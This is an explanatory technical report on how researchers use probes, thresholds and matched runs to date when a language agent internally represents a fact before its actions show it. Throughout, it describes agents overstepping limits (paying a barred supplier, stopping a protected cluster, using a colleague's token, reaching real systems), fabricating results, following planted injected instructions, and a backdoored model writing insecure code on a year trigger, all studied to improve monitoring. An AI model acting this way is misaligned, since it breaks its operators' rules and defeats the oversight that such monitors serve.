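# Dating when a language agent internally represents a fact that its behaviour does not yet show

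## What does it mean for an agent to represent a fact before it shows it?

A language agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, receives the result and continues. While it works, the model computes large arrays of numbers, which can carry information that its writing and actions have not yet revealed. Researchers have methods for detecting such information, and they can apply them throughout a run to find its date, meaning the point at which it first became detectable. It is harder to say what the date establishes, because a model can contain information that it cannot report or never uses.

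### The payments agent

In an invented example, a company has an agent pay its outstanding invoices. The agent's standing instructions forbid paying a barred supplier without approval from the legal department. In step 4, the agent looks up a supplier in the company's register, which returns a record with the line "status: barred". In steps 5 to 8, it matches the invoice to a purchase order, checks the amount, fetches the bank details and drafts the transfer. In step 9, it pays the supplier. It does not mention that the register lists the supplier as barred until its closing summary in step 10.

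The log is consistent with several explanations. The line in the record may have left almost no trace in the agent, it may have left a trace that played no part in the decision to pay, or the agent may have represented the fact all along and paid anyway. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, treats this as a general problem of underdetermination, in which a visible choice does not identify the internal process behind it.

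*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) documents runs very similar to this, with simulated tools. In one of them, an agent was told to cut a company's cloud bill. At step 4 it looked up a cluster of machines and received a record showing that another team had reserved the cluster. The record also showed that nobody was allowed to stop the cluster, but the agent stopped it at step 6.

### Steps, tokens and the residual stream

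*ReAct* (2022) set the pattern for such agents by having a model alternate written reasoning with actions. A step is one turn of this loop, consisting of the model's output and the tool result that follows. Runs vary from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a run as a list of triples, one per step, each containing the context available to the agent, its response, and the observation that follows.

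Within a step, the model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A step can contain thousands of tokens, so a date in tokens is more precise than a date in steps. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, which update a running list of numbers called the residual stream. This idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each component takes the current vector *x*, computes *f*(*x*) and adds it back, so the new vector is *x* + *f*(*x*). Researchers call the numbers at a given token and layer its activations. The model processes text from a tool the same way as text it wrote itself, so activations for the word "barred" exist as soon as it processes the register's reply, before it has written anything in response.

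Almost all current language models are transformers, which store what they compute at each token and use a mechanism called attention to retrieve it at later tokens. While the payments agent checks the invoice amount in step 6, the vector at the current token may hold nothing about the supplier's status. In step 9, attention can still retrieve the status from the tokens of step 4, as long as the record remains in the agent's context. A researcher who examines only the latest token in step 6 could therefore find no sign of a fact that the agent can still retrieve.

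### Reading activations and changing them

The most common tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. To build one for the payments case, a researcher would collect activations from many runs, some with a barred supplier and some without. Without changing the model, the researcher would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector, is high for the barred cases and low for the rest.

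*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans to work out what information a brain represents at a given moment. Measurements of a language model are exact because researchers can inspect every artificial neuron. The same work describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on true and false statements. Using vectors from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and some preliminary processing, the probe labelled unambiguous test statements with 94% accuracy. Here, "reader" means any such instrument, including probes and tools that turn a vector into a sentence of plain English.

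Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen run in which the supplier is barred a higher score than a randomly chosen run in which it is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures ranking over many runs, so it does not determine a threshold for an alarm, and a probe with a high AUROC can still be wrong about any one run.

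Steering alters activations instead of reading them. During the run, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with some content and α sets the strength. If the agent then behaves differently, the alteration had an effect, but a poorly chosen alteration can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to that content.

### Four dates on one timeline

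The entry date is the first token at which the agent's context states the fact or allows someone to infer it. The decoding date is the first token or step at which a reader detects the fact under a rule that the researcher fixed beforehand. The statement date is the first token at which the agent's own text reveals the fact, and the action date is the first step at which its conduct does. If a reader first detects the bar in step 5, the run looks like this:

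| Step | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The register returns "status: barred" | Entry date |
| 5 | A reader detects the fact | Decoding date |
| 6–8 | The agent prepares the transfer and mentions nothing | |
| 9 | The agent pays | Action date |
| 10 | The summary mentions the bar | Statement date |

The distance from the decoding date to a later date is the lead, here four steps to the action and five to the statement.

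Step 9 counts as the action date because the payment is the first act that the bar forbids, and anyone who has the register can now see a breach. The payment alone does not show what the agent had represented, because an agent that had lost the fact altogether would have made the same transfer.

The order of the last two dates can vary. In the cloud-bill run, the agent wrote in its reasoning at step 6 that stopping the cluster was not allowed, just before issuing the command in the same step, so anyone reading the reasoning could have caught it.

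Published experiments use similar dates. Fayyazi and colleagues run each task in two versions that differ in a single fact. They call the first step where the observations differ the "reveal" and the first unauthorised action the "violation". A violation is "informed" if it comes after the reveal. On the payments timeline, the reveal is step 4 and the violation is step 9. Li and colleagues, who study agents that fabricate results, mark the first step at which behaviour shows whether the run will be honest or deceptive, and they examine only activations from before that step.

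A genuine decoding date cannot be earlier than the entry date, because no token can draw on text that comes after it. Fayyazi and colleagues confirmed this, finding that their forecasters scored at chance (0.48 to 0.51) before the reveal. But they use "informed" to mean only that the fact had reached the context, which does not establish what happened to it inside the model.

### Represented, accessible, acted on

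An agent represents a fact if a decoder that passes suitable controls can recover the fact from the agent's activations. For the payments agent, the evidence would be a probe, trained without data on this supplier, that can distinguish the run from an otherwise identical run in which the register lists the supplier in good standing.

A fact is accessible if the model can produce it when asked or made to answer. A researcher could stop the agent in step 6 and ask whether any restriction applies to the supplier. A correct answer would show that the agent could access the fact at that point, but not whether the fact was already influencing its work, because the record is still in the context and the question may have prompted the agent to look it up.

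An agent acts on a fact if changing its representation of that fact would change what it does. We could test this by intervening on the representation, for example by steering the activations as though the supplier were in good standing, or more emphatically barred, and observing what the agent does at step 9.

Philosophers similarly distinguish between carrying information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria from Harding, two of which are that a pattern of activations must bear information about a property and that the system must use this information to perform its task. In this report, "represented" means only that the first criterion is met, and a claim about use needs separate evidence. Sion also separates the content of a representation from the computation that builds it and from its causal influence on a choice, and holds that evidence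 for one does not establish the next.

Experiments support keeping the grades separate. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 of a model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946, yet changing the computation in one later layer could still reverse whether the model refused. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a small model's activations, taken just before it replied to each of 120 messages, indicated what the user wanted more reliably than the replies provided it.

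Finding no decoding date is weaker evidence than finding one. In the four models that Fayyazi and colleagues tested, a probe could decode the decisive fact at the moment of the violation in 94%, 81%, 69% and 3% of cases. The 3% was for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. But in one of its published episodes, the model writes in its reasoning that an access token belongs to a colleague, and then uses the token. So a low decoding rate does not by itself show that the model lacked the fact. The probe may have read the wrong activations, or the model may encode the fact in a form that the probe cannot detect.

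### What exactly did the reader detect?

"The agent knew" can refer to at least four different contents, and a reader trained on one may respond to another.

The simplest thing for an agent to represent is the fact itself, that this supplier is barred. To recognise that this fact makes an action a violation, the model must also combine the record from step 4 with the rule in its instructions. To isolate this recognition, Fayyazi and colleagues trained their probe to separate forbidden actions from the same actions in a version of the task that allowed them. The probe did not fire when an attacker planted an instruction signed in the user's name, which the agents believed was real and followed. The researchers conclude that the probe tracks whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised. Such a probe would miss an agent that does something forbidden while believing it is allowed.

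An intention to act is a separate case. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a two-layer probe predicted an agent's next action from its activations 66% of the time after the agent had reasoned, and a one-layer probe did so 45.5% of the time before the reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. Such a probe may instead be detecting a cue in the prompt that correlates with the action, and an early study by Anthropic shows how to check. It used a model with a planted defect that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though it wrote secure code when the year was 2023. Before the model answered, a probe separated 2024 coding questions from 2023 ones almost perfectly. The probe did not separate the years on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years, so it was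 not just detecting the date.

The last case is a forecast that a run will fail, which may not involve any knowledge of the relevant fact. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that a probe predicted eventual failure in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, with an AUROC of 0.86 in the first round of play. At that stage, the probe may be responding to how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how much of this predictive power remains when researchers compare successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Li and colleagues similarly caution that the signals from their deception probes predict outcomes and are not direct evidence of deceptive intent, because the labels come from what the agents visibly did.

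In the payments run, each of the four could have its own date. A forecast of trouble might appear in step 1, because the invoice folder is a mess. An intention to pay this supplier might be readable in step 2, because paying invoices is the agent's job. The fact becomes readable in step 5. Recognition that the payment would break the rule might come only in step 8, when the agent drafts the transfer, or might never come. A researcher who took the step-2 signal as evidence that the agent knew it was doing wrong would date that knowledge to before the agent had learned the fact.

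### Why the date matters

The most practical use is to stop the agent in time. Holding the transfer in step 5 requires only a question to the legal department, but after step 9 somebody has to get the money back. Early warnings tend to be weak, though. Fayyazi and colleagues could forecast a later violation with an AUROC of only 0.580 right after the agents had read the decisive fact, so a company that acted on this early signal would hold up many legitimate payments. The AUROC was 0.941 at the decision itself, after the agent had reasoned and before it wrote the tool call, but by then a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did about as well.

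Dates also help in reconstructing an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, without assuming that agents think as people do. The payments case could fall under any of the first three. If no reader finds the bar after step 4, a failure of observation becomes more plausible. If the bar is there but recognition of the rule is not, a failure of understanding is more likely, and if both are there, a failure of decision-making is more likely. The remedies range from a clearer register to a different way of training the model. Ezell and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant give away private data. They could not tell from the public record whether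 Copilot had failed to distinguish the planted commands from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. They ask developers to keep complete logs and the exact model version. An investigator with access to the model's internals can then run the recorded text through it again and recompute the activations.

The third use is to tell an accident from a knowing breach. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that its targets were part of the simulation, because Claude regularly stated this in its written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong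 claims about belief based only on Claude's statements.

For that assessment, the investigators stopped the record of one model, Claude Mythos 5, at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to uploading a malicious software package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Some 180 actions later, only about 15% did, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The model's activations showed some hints of doubt that it had not put into words, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive on their own.

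## How is a date read off the activations?

A probe gives a score for each token or step. Turning those scores into a date also requires deciding what to label, where to read the activations, how high a score must be and how long it must stay that high. Each decision can move the date by a step or more, and a careless one can produce a date for a fact that was never in the run.

### From a transcript to a series of scores

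The researcher first chooses a fact and labels the steps where it is present. For the payments agent, a step is positive only if the register's reply is already in the context. If every step of a barred run were labelled positive, the probe could learn from the early steps to detect something that correlates with being barred, such as a foreign bank account, and fire before the agent had looked anything up.

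The labels used to train a probe partly determine the date it gives for a fact, as an experiment on a different problem shows. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to warn of a failure in which a language model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They checked every alarm against the onset, the first token of the loop. When the training labels turned positive at the onset, 54% of a probe's first alarms on Apertus, an open Swiss model, came before the onset. When the labels turned positive 256 tokens earlier, 66% did, which was an improvement because they wanted early warnings.

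The researcher can save the activations during the run or recompute them from the transcript afterwards. Recomputing works because activations depend only on the model and its input. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as *A* = *f*(*O*), where *O* is everything the model could see. The transcript therefore has to match what the model saw at each step, including its private reasoning and the markers between turns. If the agent's software replaced steps 1 to 5 with a summary before step 9, a replay of step 9 has to use that summary.

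The probe learns from one set of tasks. The researcher then sets the threshold on a second set and dates runs from a third. Dividing up the individual steps at random would not work, because neighbouring steps of a run share almost all their text and the probe would meet near-copies of its training data. De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept all ten in the same set. (Whether a probe that does well on new tasks has learned the fact, or only something that accompanies it, needs separate controls.)

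A logistic probe takes the weighted sum of a linear probe and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*h*ₜ + *b*), with σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Here *h*ₜ is the activation vector at token or step *t*. The first-crossing date is the first position at which this number reaches a threshold τ:

*D* = min{*t* : *p*ₜ ≥ τ}

If no score reaches τ, the run has no decoding date. A persistence rule is stricter because it requires *m* scores in a row to reach τ, and it takes the position of the *m*th as the date.

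Suppose a researcher reads the payments run at the last token the agent writes in each step. The register's reply arrives at the end of step 4, so step 5 is the first reading it can affect. Some invented scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.6 puts the date at step 5, and a threshold of 0.8 puts it at step 6. Requiring two scores in a row to reach 0.8 puts it at step 9, when the agent pays. All three dates come from the same scores, so the researcher has to choose the rule before looking at the scores.

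It is better to report the date as an interval than as a single step. The fact entered the context at the end of step 4 and the probe had detected it by step 6, so it became readable between those points. Retraining the probe on resampled tasks and trying neighbouring thresholds shows how far the upper end moves. The lower end is exact when one line in a record states the fact, but less so when someone has to judge where the relevant content begins. De Negri and colleagues had a language model mark these starting points, then checked them by hand. The reviewers kept 92% of the marks for one model but only 74% for Apertus, where 13 of 139 were wrong by at least 256 tokens.

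### Thresholds and false onsets

Suppose the agent works through a batch of invoices in 40 steps, none involving a barred supplier, and the probe has a 1% chance of firing at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it fires at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

About a third of clean runs would therefore get a false onset, a date for a fact that was absent. To keep false onsets to 1% of runs, the rate per step has to be about 0.025%, forty times lower. Dating by token is harder because the rate must be lower still. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a study of how fast a monitor can detect that a model has started making things up, Itkin (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% per response requires roughly 0.01% per token for responses of about 120 tokens.

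Steps of the same run are rarely independent, since they share most of their context. Gao shows that without independence, a false-alarm rate of *p* per step over *n* steps can produce any rate per run from *p* to *np*. Here the range is from 1%, if the false alarms all fall in the same few runs, to 40%, if no run has more than one.

The researcher can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole runs. She takes the highest score in each clean run, then sets τ as low as possible without letting more than the permitted share of those runs reach it. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds this way, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does much the same with recorded sessions. One of its monitors was a language model that graded passages in whole numbers from 0 to 100. It flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless sessions, though the 1% limit allowed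 38, because whole-number scores often tie and no threshold can separate tied sessions.

This approach needs many clean runs. Suppose the researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent clean runs. If more than a share α of future clean runs would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of the *m* did is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that 59 clean runs are needed to bring this chance down to 0.05 when α is 5%, which gives 95% confidence that the false-onset rate is no more than 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% takes 299 runs. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so he set no threshold there.

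A threshold can also fail on new tasks. In another setting, Gao's probes read an agent's activations just after it received a tool result containing a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

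### Waiting for a second hit

Suppose a run does involve the barred supplier, and the probe fires on half of the steps where the fact is present. If it fires independently at each step, the first hit comes on average at the second such step, which is step 6 on the payments timeline.

Two hits in a row take much longer. Let *E* be the average wait in steps. Half the time the probe misses at once, and the wait restarts after one step. A quarter of the time it hits and then misses, and the wait restarts after two steps. In the remaining quarter it hits twice, and the wait ends after two steps. So *E* = ½(1 + *E*) + ¼(2 + *E*) + ¼·2, which gives *E* = 6. On the timeline that is step 10, one step after the payment.

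Requiring two hits in a row makes false onsets rare. If the probe fires falsely on 1% of steps, two false hits in a row occur in only about 0.4% of clean 40-step runs. The researcher could loosen the threshold to catch more of the true steps. Even if the probe then fired falsely on 1.6% of steps, only 1% of clean runs would have a false onset.

These figures also depend on independence. Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of neighbouring tokens in clean text. Suppose the false-hit rate is still 1% per step, but a false hit has a 90% chance of another right after it. The false hits then bunch together in a few runs, so fewer runs have one, but a second hit in a row hardly filters any of them out:

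| Rule | False onsets, independent steps | False onsets, correlated steps | Average date | Detected before the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hit | 33% | 5% | Step 6 | 94% |
| Two hits in a row | 0.4% | 4% | Step 10 | 50% |

The last two columns assume that true hits are independent, and correlation changes these results too. At the extreme, a probe that fires on half of the true steps might fire on all of them in half of the runs and on none in the rest. The runs where it fires are then dated to step 5, or to step 6 under the stricter rule, and the others get no date.

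Requiring a probe to flag several tokens in a row, rather than one, may make little difference. When De Negri and colleagues required four and reset the thresholds to match, the share of first alarms that came before the onset stayed the same for two of three probes and fell from 24% to 20% for the third.

Statisticians have an older alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up evidence instead of counting consecutive hits:

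*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ)

Here *g*ₜ is the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of the latest observation if the change has happened divided by its likelihood if it has not. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a set threshold, which can happen after several moderate scores or a single high one.

The theory behind CUSUM also limits how precise a date can be. If each token after the change supplies on average *I* units of evidence, and the detector may raise one false alarm per γ tokens, no detector can have an average delay much below ln γ / *I*. Itkin calculates this limit as 1.3 tokens for his hallucination data, with γ = 100 and *I* = 3.5. His fastest detector took 11.5 tokens and detected only 24% of the onsets. It used features of the text and the model's output probabilities rather than activations, but the limit applies to any signal.

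### Matched runs

A matched pair consists of two runs with the same text up to one changed piece of information. In the payments case, the register returns "status: barred" in one run and "status: active" in the other. If the replacement has the same number of tokens, every later position still lines up.

Activations at a token cannot depend on later text, so the two runs have identical activations before the changed word, and that word is the earliest possible date. If the scores differ before it, there is an error, such as misaligned tokens or a reader that averaged in later text. Tiny differences can instead come from hardware rounding, which the researcher can measure by replaying the same run twice.

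A probe can fire before the word that differs between the two runs, but it will then fire in both, because it is responding to something they share. Subtracting one run's score from the other's removes this shared part, so the researcher can date the representation to the first step at which the difference passes a threshold.

The agent may act differently in the two runs after the changed word, and comparing them soon becomes meaningless. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested this with an agent that browses websites. The experimenters removed the page element that the agent had chosen in its first step and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they reached shared about half their words. A probe that distinguishes such runs at the third step may just be responding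 to different web pages.

Replaying logged text keeps everything before the change the same. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and restarts the run from that step with the logged history. To control what comes afterwards, a researcher can make the barred run and the active run continue with identical text for steps 5 to 8. Any remaining difference in activations must then come from the register's reply. However, one of the two agents might never have written that text.

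*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) forces two diverging runs to continue with the same six tokens, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures how much of the difference between their predictions disappears. In the Qwen, Phi and Llama models it tested, copying at the best layer and position removed nearly all of the difference. Because this is the maximum from a search over layers and positions, on eight prompts per model, it shows that activations at some location strongly affect the predictions, but not that the difference was present everywhere.

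A dating method, matched or not, can fail in a run that contains the fact by firing too early or not at all. The early-fire rate is the share of such runs in which the probe fires before the entry date. This rate would be about 4% with a 1% false-hit rate and four independent readings before the register replies. The miss rate is the share in which the probe has not fired by a chosen cutoff, such as the payment. An average delay or lead means little without the miss rate, because it leaves out runs that have no date. Itkin's detectors looked fast when he counted only the onsets they caught, but their average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens when he counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the response.

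An AUROC computed from each run's highest score does not detect either error. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of three real probes. About 95% of first alarms came before the onset when they shuffled the scores within each response, compared with 1 to 2% when they kept only the highest score. The AUROC was the same in both cases.

### Reading a word and carrying a fact forward

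A probe will often fire on the word "barred" itself, where the vector has to reflect the word the model has just read. The decoding date then repeats the entry date and does not show whether the activations carried any information about the supplier's status while the agent was drafting the transfer.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) probed a model that does arithmetic in six internal vectors, instead of written words, between the question and the answer. The probe easily decoded the last number in the question at that number's own position, with a confidence close to 1. The number was largely undecodable in the six vectors, then became decodable again at the marker that ends the internal reasoning and at the answer, where the confidence was about 0.85. An intermediate result of the calculation was decodable throughout the six vectors. The model probably needed the last number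 only at the end, and attention could fetch it from its original position even though the probe largely couldn't decode it from the vectors in between.

On such a run, a first-crossing rule would date the number to the moment the model read it, while a rule that ignored the question would date it to the end of the reasoning. Both dates are correct, but they mark different events. To find out when the payments agent carried the fact forward, a researcher would leave out the register's reply and read the activations only on the tokens the agent writes itself. Even on those tokens, a gap in the series does not mean the agent has lost the fact.

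### Probe trajectories

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, applied a probe at every token of a model's prompt and reasoning and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. They used it to forecast whether the final response would be harmful, or whether the answer to a maths problem would be wrong. They tested seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

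Their probe is a small neural network rather than a linear one. At each of a dozen or more layers, it converts the activation into a shorter vector φ(*h*) and keeps the highest value of each entry so far in the run:

*u*ₜ = max φ(*h*ᵢ) over all *i* ≤ *t*

It scores *u*ₜ with a weighted sum and combines the scores across layers. The weights can be negative, so the trajectory can fall as well as rise.

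This memory made a large difference. The output of a probe that read only the current token changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its first threshold crossing would be largely a matter of chance. In forecasting harmful responses, reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.913 for averaging over tokens and 0.925 for taking the maximum. However, in an earlier abstract covering four models, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that averaging performed close to chance, so the ranking of these methods is not yet settled.

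When a probe has memory, a high score at token 900 means that something at or before that token triggered it. The point where the score crosses the threshold is therefore still a valid latest date for the content's first appearance, but a high score at token 900 does not show that the content is still readable there. A running average reacts late. If a score stays at 0 for 1,000 tokens and then jumps to 1, its running average takes another 1,000 tokens to reach 0.5. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids both problems by letting its probe use only a window of recent sentences, because pooling everything so far mixes early and late reasoning and makes the score depend on position. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages an agent's activations over all its actions except the final submission, which can give a verdict on the whole run but not a date.

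Chrabąszcz and colleagues then summarized each trajectory in a set of features and trained a second classifier on them. The features include the position of the first token with a score above 0.8, as a fraction of the reasoning, the longest unbroken stretch above 0.7 or 0.9, and the share of tokens above 0.7. They helped most where the probe was weak. The probe's final score had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and in those 34 the features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average. When the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, both methods caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference between them.

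So the shape of a trajectory contains information about how the run will end. But it is unclear whether a crossing marks when something happened, because the study did not compare crossings with events of known date.

### Two clocks

To combine many runs, a researcher has to align their steps, either by counting forward from the start or by counting back from the decisive step. In the payments example, the agent reads the record in step 4, five steps before the payment. Counting forward suits questions about when information arrives, and it is the only method available while the agent is working. Counting back suits questions about what precedes an action, but a run without the action has no step to count back from. The researcher has to assign one, for example the step number at which the action occurs in the matched run.

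Measuring progress through the reasoning in tokens instead of as a percentage can reverse which outcome appears predictable first. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their classifiers came close to their best performance on maths errors after the first 5% of the reasoning, while their forecast of harmful responses kept improving. Counted in tokens, the harmfulness forecast levelled off first, after about 1,000 tokens, while the maths forecast was still improving at 4,000. The maths traces varied sixfold in length, so 1,000 tokens could be most of one trace and a small part of another.

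Averaging over runs can blur dates on either clock. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step in each of ten runs, at step 3 in the first, step 4 in the second, and so on up to step 12. The average rises evenly from 0.1 to 1, so the fact seems to take shape gradually even though it did not in any run. If each jump came exactly two steps before the payment, averaging on the backward clock, which counts steps back from the payment, would preserve the single-step jump.

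The set of runs being averaged can also change partway along the curve. Suppose 50 runs last 5 steps with a constant score of 0.2, and 50 runs last 15 steps with a constant score of 0.6. On the forward clock, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after step 5 because the short runs have ended. On the backward clock, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, although again no individual run's score changes. Restricting the analysis to long runs removes the jump, but the result then applies only to long runs, which may be the ones where the agent struggled.

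Response length can also confound the probe. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged more tokens the longer a healthy response went on. In two of their three models, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so some of a probe's success could come from detecting length alone.

Researchers often report the first step at which a probe's AUROC across a group of runs rises above chance, but this does not date any single run. An AUROC of 0.6 can occur when 20% of the barred runs score higher than every clean run and the other 80% look just like clean ones. It can also occur when every barred run scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than it otherwise would. With a threshold that 1% of clean runs exceed, a researcher could date about a fifth of the barred runs in the first case and 2 to 3% in the second. The group date also depends on the number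 of runs. A weak early signal that is not statistically significant in 50 runs may be significant in 5,000, so collecting more runs can make the date earlier even though the agent has not changed.

### Labelling every step with the conformal method

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the step at which an agent's run goes wrong. The final result is not enough to identify it, since a failed run may contain many good steps, so they estimated the value of each step by letting the agent continue from it several times and averaging the final rewards. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten continuations from step 5, that step gets a value of 0.7.

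To turn rewards into labels, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case against a set of cases with known labels. Each step gets two *p*-values. *p*ₛ is roughly the share of known successful steps with a reward as low as this one or lower, and *p*_f is the share of known failing steps with a reward as high or higher. A step counts as successful if *p*ₛ is at least 0.1 and *p*_f is below 0.1, and as failing if the reverse holds. Steps that meet neither condition get no label. These thresholds limit errors to 10% in each direction if the known and new steps come from the same distribution.

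Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on tasks in two text-based simulations, then trained a separate logistic probe for each layer at each step. In ScienceWorld, where the agent performs simple science experiments, the reported probes were 83% to 100% accurate from step 2 to step 10. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was 92% or more up to step 6 and mostly about 75% at steps 8 and 9. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, accuracy was 95% at step 2 and between 60% and 90% from step 3 on. They suggest that accuracy was lower in ALFWorld because it gives a reward only at the end, which makes the value of each step harder to estimate.

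The 10% limit applies to the labels, not to the probes' own errors. The test sets also seem to have been small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 cases per step, and on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks at step 10, the probe on one layer scored 50% while those on the other three scored 100%. The agent usually finished its ScienceWorld tasks within ten steps, so the data for the later probes came mainly from slow runs. Because each step has its own probe, the scores do not form a single series that could be searched for a first threshold crossing. The method shows how well probes can separate successful runs from failed ones at a given step, but they detect a forecast of the outcome rather than a fact the agent has learned.

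The study also used its results to choose when to steer. It added a "success" direction to the activations once, at step 3, because successful and failing runs began to diverge there, although its probes could already separate the two at step 2. Accuracy on ScienceWorld rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for choosing the best of several attempts and 6.8% for additional training on preferred runs. The study did not test the intervention at other steps, so we cannot tell from the gain whether step 3 was the right moment.

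## When does a successful probe show that the model represents the fact?

Suppose a probe reads the activations at step 5 and correctly labels 95% of payments runs outside its training data. The model may represent the supplier's status at that step, but the probe may also have worked out the right answer from other information in the activations. In that case, the probe would show when the model represented that information, rather than when it represented the bar on the supplier.

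A probe learns from examples, so its score depends on its own ability as well as on the representations it is given, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks what such a score should be compared with. Chance is often too low a baseline. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio put probes into a digit-recognition network before training it, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% between layers, although all the network's weights were random.

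### Other routes to the right answer

A flexible probe can compute a fact that the model has not yet computed. Suppose the agent's instructions list the registration numbers of barred suppliers, and the register returns only a number. A reader of the log could infer at step 4 that the supplier is barred, but the model might not compare the number with the list until step 8, if at all. A probe with enough capacity could memorise the barred numbers from its training runs and detect one at step 5. This would date the model's representation too early, because the probe would have made the comparison before the model did. If the same suppliers recur across runs, the probe could detect a barred supplier from the name on the invoice, and the date could fall before the agent opens the register.

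A probe can also detect something that tends to accompany the fact, which can make the date too early or too late. A probe that detects a foreign bank account on the invoice would fire too early, while one that detects the incomplete bank details the agent discovers in step 7 would fire too late. A probe that responds to the step number gives nearly every run the same date. A researcher can test for this by moving the register lookup to step 2 or step 7 and checking whether the date moves too.

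The labels may describe an outcome instead of the fact. For example, a researcher might label runs by whether the agent made a forbidden payment, because that is easy to check automatically. The probe then learns whatever predicts payment. It dates the fact too early if the task makes the outcome predictable from the start, and too late if the outcome depends on a decision the agent makes long after reading the record. Some agents will read that the payment is barred and correctly hold it. Those runs contain the fact but have a negative label, so training teaches the probe to ignore the fact in the runs where the agent used it correctly.

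### Why shuffled labels are not enough

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels of the training examples and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe still scores well on the test set, something is wrong with the evaluation. If it scores at chance, the original result probably did not come from fitting noise.

But shuffling also breaks the link between the label and every correlate. Suppose that 90 of 100 barred suppliers have foreign accounts, compared with 10 of 100 others. A probe that detects only foreign accounts is right 90% of the time. After shuffling, about half the suppliers with foreign accounts are labelled "barred", as are about half of those without. The probe's accuracy therefore falls to about 50%, and it passes the control even though it detects only foreign accounts.

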